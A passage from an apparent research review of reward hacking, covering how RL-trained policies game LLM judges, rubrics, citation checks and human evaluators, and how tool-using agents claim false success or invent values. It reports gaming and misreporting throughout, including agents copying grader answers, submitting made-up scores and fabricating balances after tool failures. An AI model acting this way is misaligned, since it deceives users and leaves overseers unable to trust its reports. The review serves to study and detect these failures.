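Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what happens once the policy has changed. In the table's run with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, "{" began to spread rapidly at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, but by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". This happened because each response is compared with its group's average. The judge accepts "{" 69% of the time, so as "{" fills the groups, the average acceptance rate rises towards 69% and writing "{" no longer beats the average. "Thought process:" still beats it because the judge accepts that opening 86% of the time.

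In six runs in the whole study, another pattern later replaced the one that spread first, and each time the replacement had a higher false-positive rate. A pattern can take over this way only if the policy is still writing it after the first pattern has spread. In one of the two-pattern runs, the policy had stopped writing the pattern with the higher false-positive rate, so the first pattern was not replaced.

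This makes it harder to protect a judge by fixing its flaws one at a time. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same pattern spread first as before. In the other two, it blocked the pattern that had spread first, and a different one spread only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system message with an acceptance rate of 30%. The judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the message had almost no advantage and never spread.

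### Planted patterns and natural ones

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers planted the patterns. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers they sampled from the original model matched any of the 14 kinds of junk, or about one in 9,000. Even if a judge accepted all such answers, a step of 256 answers would produce about 0.03 rewards for junk, and a full run of 300 steps would produce about 8. Exploitation in the planted runs took at least 234 such rewards. As expected, the three runs without planted junk showed no exploitation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first when it can find several, but they don't establish how often ordinary training lets a policy find any of them.

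It does sometimes happen without planting, as in the collapses that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues saw. Scale may be part of the reason. Each step in Huang and colleagues' training had 8,192 answers, 32 times as many as in Lyu and colleagues' runs. At one junk reply per 9,000 answers, their policy would have produced roughly 400 by step 450, when the exploitation became visible. The comparison is rough because the policy was a different model, the judge would have rejected some of the junk, and a single reward counts for less in a larger step. The openers in Zhao and colleagues' run may also be easier to produce by chance than "{", because many ordinary solutions begin with one and the policy only has to stop early.

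Lyu and colleagues could also calculate exposure only for patterns that somebody had already listed. The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiments were not on any list, and they were far more common than junk. According to Wang's figures, roughly 9% of the policy's answers before training were errors that the judge would reward, while an exposure of 1.92 in 256 answers is less than 1%. Wang's policies may have ended up with ordinary-looking mistakes instead of stray symbols because they were already making such mistakes often. But these mistakes are not a single pattern, so a developer would have to work out what the accepted ones have in common before calculating an exposure for them.

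## What do persuasive but unsupported answers look like?

On factual questions, a policy can win approval for an unsupported claim by presenting it well. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found an example by accident while training four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, Su trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA alone, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the judge's pass rate jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su had kept out of training. Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught a small model the answers to SimpleQA.

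Su first searched each response for the correct answer or its main words. In a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, the judge accepted 31.3% of the trained model's responses, but only 6.7% of all its responses contained the correct answer. About 85% of the accepted responses did not contain it. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.) A word search is a crude check because it can miss a correct paraphrase, but the two measures were close for the untrained model, with 5.3% of responses accepted and 8.0% containing the answer.

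Random grading errors could not explain the gap, because the pass rate stayed between 32% and 34% when Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. This model stood out for its layout. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A "Key context" section, which Su describes as fabricated, appeared in 55% of its answers, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

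To test whether layout was the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, then had the judge regrade them. The untrained model's pass rate on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and other models that had not gamed the judge gained 11 to 13 points. The model that had gamed it lost 4 points on HotpotQA, which Su takes as a sign that it had already found the style the judge passed most often. But it gained 10 points on SimpleQA, which doesn't fit that explanation. When a newer OpenAI model did the reformatting, the model that had gamed the judge lost a little on both sets, while the others gained 12 to 17 points. The test has a gap because the reformatting models can answer some of these questions themselves and may have corrected a few answers. Su does not report searching the reformatted answers for correct ones.

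Su then replaced the judge's long grading prompt, full of worked examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The behaviour has not come back in many later runs. The new prompt may be the reason, but the behaviour had appeared in only one of the 12 runs that used the old prompt (the other four runs had only maths rewards). At that rate, there would be about an 18% chance of it not appearing in 20 more runs with the old prompt.

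### Rewards from a checklist

Open-ended questions have no single correct answer to compare with, so developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria marked as met}}{\text{total weight of all criteria}}$$

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, print the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Some of its 16 criteria concern the facts, such as the range of one to four years. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two medical names used at least twice each. An answer can meet these wording and formatting criteria and still get the ages wrong.

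The policy isn't given the rubric, so it has to learn which criteria rubrics tend to include. Many criteria are generic, such as whether an answer is well organised. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can therefore earn the reward for organisation across questions, whatever the summary contains.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46%. By then the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science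 question reached the length limit.

A policy can fool a stronger judge too. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. A rising score from a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence of quality. A falling score is more informative here, because a constant bias in either judge could not make the training judge's score rise while the stronger judge's score falls.

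### Where the undeserved credit comes from

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined the individual criteria behind this kind of divergence. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, again with GPT-4o-mini as one of the judges. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria on which the policy had newly gained credit and had three stronger models check whether it deserved that credit. Over training, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

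The team used a language model to sort 53,447 such errors from four runs. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug but not its dose when the criterion required both. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated or explained. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea without making the required point.

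The mix of errors barely changed during training. As in the maths experiments, the policy received more of the undeserved credit that the judge was already giving, without needing a new way to exploit it.

A judge can also apply the rubric well and still reward a worse answer. In another medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues used a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

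This probably happens because rubrics mostly list things to include. In the rubrics analysed, about 90% of the weight went to content, disclaimers or formatting that should be present, and only 9% to checking facts or ruling things out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. The medical answers became 2.8 times as long and made more claims, including more false ones.

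The grading instructions partly explain the size of the preference for the original model. For grading without a rubric, the researchers told the models to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises longer answers even if they have the same share of false claims as shorter ones.

### Planting one bias at a time

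Several of a judge's biases can act at once in ordinary training, which makes it hard to tell which one the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second checked only for a chosen feature, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. An answer that scored 0.4 on the rubric and had the feature would thus beat one that scored 0.8 without it.

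The experiments tested four features: particular words, a fixed three-part layout, warm or reassuring phrases, and self-praise. Self-praise was often a closing note claiming that the answer met the user's requirements. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained separately for each combination of feature and task type (instruction following or health questions), which made eight settings.

In six of the eight, the reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The researchers dated the start of gaming to the step at which the reward had pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

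| Training tasks | Feature with the bonus | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | Reassuring phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

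Training with no bonus raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 on instruction following and from 42.8 to 47.4 on health. Every policy that gamed the reward scored lower than the policies trained with no bonus. Those that learned self-praise scored lowest, well below the untrained model on both benchmarks.

Features that often accompanied good answers spread sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced these features along with the good answers, and reinforced self-praise less because it was more common in bad answers. Alternatively, self-praise may have been rarer at the start, in which case Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure would predict the same delay. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two settings where gaming did not appear, which were reassuring phrases in instruction-following tasks and the three-part layout in health answers.

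Every feature except the three-part layout spread quickly once it had caught on. When asked to produce the layout, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. Raising or lowering the bonus had little effect on how fast the layout spread.

These runs are good evidence of what a policy does when a judge strongly rewards a feature. They don't show that real judges reward self-praise this strongly, because the researchers set the size of the bonus.

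### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations make a research report look well supported, whether or not the cited pages back up its claims. Rewarding a web-search agent for a correct final answer doesn't prevent unsupported claims. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining the Evidence* that an agent can follow up only some of the clues in a question, invent the rest and still name the right person or place. The reward then reinforces the invented steps along with the answer.

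Their alternative splits each question into short factual statements. A statement passes if the final response names the people, places or things involved, the cited pages fully support the statement, and a chain of supported statements links it to the answer. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.7 plus up to 0.3 more, depending on how many of its statements pass compared with the best attempt in its group.

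The judge for this reward checks a statement against the combined text of all the cited pages, so an agent could game it by citing everything it had found. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses to limit this. A citation placed next to the wrong claim can still pass if another cited page supports that claim.

Their results suggest that rewarding only the final answer teaches some bad habits. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, their 30-billion-parameter agent scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning with a 128,000-token limit. It scored 18.9% after training on final answers alone, compared with 24.8% after training with the citation checks. With the 64,000-token limit used in training, however, the answer-only reward raised the score from 12.2% to 16.0%. These scores measure correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about unsupported claims.

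The wording of a citation check can also let unsupported claims through. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a recall score of zero to a factual claim that needs a citation and has none. For claims with a citation, its precision check rates the cited passage as relevant if it supports some of the claim's key points. Suppose a report claims that a drug halves deaths and has no side effects, and cites a passage that supports only the claim about deaths. The passage would count as relevant, although half of the claim has no support. A separate test would have to check whether the passage supports the whole claim.

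Yang and colleagues' science run suggests that answers can score highly with little proper citation. After 600 training steps, the training judge accepted 89.5% of all criteria, while the stronger judge accepted 46%. Of the criteria that required citations, the stronger judge accepted only 0.5%. Training may not have caused the poor citation, since the policy appears to have answered from memory, without a search tool, and may have been just as bad at citing sources before training.

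### Revising an essay to please a model

A judge's score can also diverge from quality without any updates to the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times. A second copy of GPT-3.5 judged each round, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10. They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, three of whom rated each version using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

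The model judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The scores and ratings agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one revision or dropped in the later rounds.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so something about the running conversation had inflated the judge's scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

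GPT-4 showed a milder version. Its scores were also too high, but the human ratings of its later drafts went up as well.

Starting a new conversation with the judge may remove much of the score inflation that comes from repeated revision. It doesn't help once training has changed the answers, as Zhou found when the original, untrained model graded them.

### Which features have evidence from training

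Researchers often test a judge for bias by showing it two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. Su's reformatting test shows the limits of such static tests. Adding structure raised the scores of every ungamed model in the test, but the model learned to exploit this bias in only one of the 12 runs with that judge.

Of the ways to game a judge, layout has the best evidence from training runs. Models learned to use it in Su's run and in Yang and colleagues' runs, although nobody had planted a bias in any of them.

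Answers also grew longer without any planted bias, reaching 4.1 times their original length in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge. But the added length may be a by-product of addressing more of the rubric. Judges don't always favour longer answers either, since the wrong maths answers they accepted were mostly the shorter ones.

The detailed evidence on self-praise comes from the runs in which Wang and colleagues planted a bonus, but self-praise also occurs without one. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models in training fooled the rubric judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

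Confidence is harder to separate from content. Lyu and colleagues' runs come closest to separating them, because their judge had a real weakness. An empty claim that theorems proved the answer became more common during training, but only after the researchers had taught the policy to write it.

The evidence that models learn to agree with the reader is even weaker. Wang and colleagues cite static tests in which judges favoured sycophantic answers, and reports of a flattering tone in models trained on rubrics. The answers in their own runs included reassuring phrases but no agreement with a reader's stated opinion. People who read an answer about their own views may also react to flattery differently than a model judge does.

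## How can an agent be rewarded for tool use that did not do the job?

An agent that uses tools does its work outside the conversation, in files, databases, web pages and the like, which its judge usually can't inspect. Some judges read only the agent's final report and others read the whole trace, but both have to infer from text whether a booking changed or a file exists.

A *brittle trace* is one that wins approval even though its actions had no effect, its answer depends on an invented value, or its method works only for the graded case. Most of the evidence on brittle traces comes from agents that researchers tested but did not train, so it indicates only what training could reinforce.

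### Runs that changed nothing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those (36% of failures, or about 6% of all runs) the agent claimed to have finished.

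Such false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Agents may claim success less often when the customer can contradict them. But telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and it may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's closing message. Confident wording raised their completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36, whether or not the agent had done the task. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls, not the closing message. They judged largely by how much the agent had done, and scored only 0.54, close to chance, at separating false successes from failures that the agent admitted. Telling the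 judges that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change did not solve the problem.

The traces did contain useful information. Simple classifiers based on word or call frequencies scored 0.83 on unseen customer-service tasks and 0.95 on unseen AppWorld tasks. These classifiers learned from labelled examples of false success, whereas the judges had only their instructions. But a classifier like this might make a poor reward, because a policy could learn to avoid the penalised wording without doing any more of the work.

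A judge can also mark successful runs as failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that Mistral-Small-24B, given full transcripts of customer-service runs, flagged 97% of them as failures, including all 64 successes. Some of these tasks require no change to the database, and a successful run can end with the same hand-off to a human as a failed one, so the transcript does not always show whether the run succeeded. The test used one judge with one prompt, and another might do better.

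### Judges that reward effort

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges choose between two traces for the same task. They gave 21 language models and reward models 1,171 pairs in which one trace was better. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy and GPT-5 averaged 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When a task did not need tools, the judges often marked down a direct answer and preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls. In long conversations, they often overlooked a safety violation at the end if many helpful turns came before it. Some judges rewarded an agent for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. Judges also tended to credit an agent for retrying a failed call, even when it repeated the identical call with no reason to expect a different result.

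Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that a policy could exploit the first of these biases by padding its traces with tool calls. They did not train a policy to see whether this happens, and they do not report how often each bias occurs.

The judges' accuracy was fairly stable on short inputs but fell sharply on long ones, and several judges did worse than chance beyond 32,000 tokens. That last result probably rests on few cases. The longest single trace in the benchmark is under 30,000 tokens, so only the longest pairs could exceed 32,000 together.

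A judge would probably score above 70% on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose or built the worse traces to be hard to spot. Other language models supplied the labels treated as correct. Two people checked a sample of 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task), but their agreement doesn't show how often the labels were right.

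### Values that no tool returned

An invented value can make a failed run look complete. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance or a patient's latest blood result. They forced the model to call a tool and made the tool return something unusable. All the records were fictional, so the model had no other way to know the answer.

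A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's output did not support, or if it refused with a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances. A larger Gemini model applied these labels. With a neutral prompt, 10.2% of responses to 688 questions were dishonest. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% were, and nearly all of those presented unsupported values.

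| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Time-out error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "OK", with out-of-date or unavailable data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the field needed | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
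| "OK", cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |

When the tool reported an error, the model almost always reported the failure honestly. It did worse when the tool reported success and the model had to notice for itself that the value was missing or useless.

Sethi and colleagues also count an answer as a fabrication if it repeats the tool's unusable text as though it were the value, so the highest rates, including the 45.3%, don't show how often the model made up a plausible value. The difference matters because a customer will notice that something is wrong with a balance of "[REDACTED]" but not with a made-up balance of "$4,182.30".

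The prompt to rely on the tool also increased fabrication in the three other models tested, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Under the standard prompts of three popular agent frameworks, Gemini's dishonesty rate was between 12% and 25%, although two of those figures come from a different test procedure.

The model could usually tell that a call had failed once it had to say so, which suggests that little of the dishonesty came from not recognising failed calls. When the researchers told it to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had worked, the dishonesty rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Among the paired responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

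A judge that reads only the final report can't tell an invented balance from a real one, and it may score an honest report of failure lower because the user did not get an answer. It might catch the invention if it also saw the tool's output.

### Work that fits only the graded case

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis and programming, and recorded every command they ran. Programs scored the work, so this is evidence of reward hacking in general, not of judge-gaming. But a judge that saw only the finished files would struggle to spot several of the shortcuts the models took.

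In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. Instead of searching the log, it copied them from the grader's index. The answer was correct, but the method would fail on any log without such an index. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and measure its accuracy. It submitted made-up scores and an empty file in place of the model, and passed because the checker tested only whether both were present.

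The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Thaman scored correctness separately, so a run with a shortcut may still have completed the task. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, the rate rose for every model, reaching 19.6% for o3 and 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest agents may behave differently.

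In chains of linked tasks, shortcuts were rare when the chain had one or two steps and became much more common at the fifth step. That was the first step whose result the agent could not check for itself, because the grader used hidden data. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't tell whether honest work has succeeded.

DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples, so reinforcement learning may well explain the difference. However, all of their later training differed, and the comparison doesn't test whether a judge's approval contributed.

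Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar shortcut in agents that review commercial contracts. The agents found results from earlier test runs in their workspace, copied the expected answers, and scored perfectly on 47 cases. Without those files or any tools, the same agent scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the copying because one test case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, an answer that no honest reading of the contract would produce.

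### Rewriting instructions to please a judge

Wahi mainly studies optimisation that changes an agent's instructions without changing the model's parameters. A language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions, and the system keeps a new version if its score doesn't fall. The judge's mistakes can therefore affect the instructions in much the same way as they affect a policy in training.

In one case, the judge compared the agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's. The rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems.

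Each figure comes from a single run, and most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases. But repeating an unchanged test usually altered the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points. Wahi also found this kind of judge rejecting a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the rise may have come from the new preamble leading the judge to accept explanations that were already correct. That would mean the earlier score was too low, not that the agent had improved.

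### A training run with a judge that its developers call reliable

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for trace judges from a training run. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to find and call tools in a simulated environment. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received the user's task, the tool results and the final answer. It gave separate verdicts on whether the answer completed the task, whether the tool results supported the answer's claims, and whether those results were sufficient for the task. On 100 reference traces, these verdicts agreed with human labels 89%, 83% and 81% of the time, respectively, and the team concluded that the judge provides a reliable reward.

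The agent did improve with reinforcement learning. Its score on ToolBench, where a different model (GPT-4.1) judges success, rose from 31.9% to 49.7%. Its accuracy on API-Bank, where a program compares the agent's calls with the correct ones, rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. These gains are good evidence of real learning. The agent also did not pad its traces with extra actions. It averaged 6.6 actions per ToolBench task, less than a quarter as many as an untrained model of the same size that searched through alternative plans.

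Completion of API-Bank tasks rose less, from 10 to 12 out of 50. Some judge-gaming could produce a gain of 18 points according to a judge and 4 points according to a program, but there are other explanations. The training data included tasks from ToolBench's training set, API-Bank may be harder, and a difference of two tasks could be chance. The judge also supplied only part of the reward, and other parts depended on the format, the plan and whether the agent called the right tools.

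When the tools fail, an agent that invents an answer never scores lower than one that admits the failure, and occasionally scores higher. An honest report that the tools returned nothing useful scores −0.5, the lowest value, because the task remains undone. An invented answer also scores −0.5 if the judge catches it, but it scores 0.5 if the judge wrongly accepts it as complete and supported while noting the lack of evidence. This inconsistency triggers one regrading, which would catch some of these cases.

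If one invented answer in a group of eight is accepted and the other seven attempts score −0.5, its advantage on this part of the reward is about 2.47, the same as for a lone accepted answer under GRPO. The other seven, including any honest reports, get about −0.35 each. Sethi and colleagues found that an untrained model reports announced failures honestly, and this reward could gradually undo that habit. The design works better when the tools return enough evidence, because a complete answer then scores 1.5 if all its claims are supported and 0 if it contains unsupported claims.

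### What agreement figures leave open

An agreement rate combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. Suppose 85 of the 100 reference traces complete the task. A judge that accepts all 85, plus 11 of the 15 incomplete ones, agrees with people 89% of the time. A judge that rejects all 15 incomplete traces and 11 of the complete ones has the same agreement rate. The first judge's false-positive rate is 73%, and the second's is zero. If the policy completes 30% of its tasks, the first judge passes 81% of its traces and the second passes 26%.

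A sample of 100 traces will also usually miss rare weaknesses. If a brittle kind of trace appears once in 1,000 attempts, the sample has a 90% chance of containing none. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,048 traces per update for 128 updates, about 262,000 in all. Such a trace would come up roughly 260 times during that training, even if it never became more common.

The agreement rate also applies only to traces like those in the sample, and training changes the traces an agent produces. Yue and colleagues labelled reference traces, so their figures don't show how often people would agree with the judge about the trained agent's own traces.

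Developers can also overfit the judge. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 code directories until it matched human experts' exact scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. If the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Part of this drop may come from the reference scores, because people scored only 15 directories and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest.

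An error score can also improve when the judge stops producing scores. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic rewrite replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 every time. This default was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken judge as the best version.

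To check whether a judge is still reliable, people would need to label traces from the trained agent and report the traces the judge wrongly accepted separately from those it wrongly rejected. They would also need to see the final state of the files or database.

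## Are human evaluators misled in the same way?

Most experiments on judge-gaming use a model as the judge, because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. People might be harder to fool, since they can look things up, run a program or notice that an argument makes no sense. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) is the main test of this. The researchers trained models with RLHF on two tasks and ran 150 hours of human evaluation. People accepted the models' wrong answers far more often after the training, although the models were hardly more accurate. But a later review of the code found problems in the training that change what this result means.

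### Stories and programs

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, an average of 34 per problem. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

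The team used two reward models for the stories. The "task-specific" model was trained on human verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the "general" model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so the team imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise. This rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

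People judged the models only before and after training. For the stories, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes most people about 15 minutes, so the freelancers could only skim or search it. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

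| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise.

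With the task-specific reward, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. The table also suggests that they became worse at recognising correct answers. About half of the answers to the two-option questions were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false-positive rate should have raised approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only 6 points, so the share of correct answers that people accepted probably fell by about 12 points. This estimate is rough because the false-positive rate comes from a subset of the questions.

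Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Nor did it come from less effort, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories with both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the policies on correctness alone. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. But in the story task, this control also removed any reward for a good argument; the arguments stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". The control therefore does not show what would happen if a well-informed judge rewarded the arguments.

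### How the trained models persuaded people

The untrained story model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model backed wrong answers with more believable quotations and statistics. It also picked real passages that seemed to support the wrong option. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model argued for a single option throughout.

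On programming problems, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but failed the first test the evaluator tried. One would expect this result because the reward was based on the two easiest tests, and people also tend to write easy tests.

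The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. Nothing in the reward favoured unreadable code, so the unreadability was probably a by-product of something else in the training.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. The probe detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues studied.

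### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on this work, report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the original code gave the reward models for the stories the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. These models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

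The policy also saw very little of each story, because the code cut stories to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions. By its assessment, about 88% of the shortened training stories and 86% of the shortened validation stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

A policy in this position can do little to raise its accuracy, so it can earn more reward only by writing more persuasive arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy came to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original team's starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

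The original paper does not make this clear. Its appendix omits the story from the listed inputs of both the reward model and the policy, even though the policy did receive part of it. A reader could reasonably have assumed that both models had the text.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the programming result.

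### Training again with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the story task with the general reward. With the original set-up, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and gave both models the full story. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the prompts for both models.

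| Set-up | Full story? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
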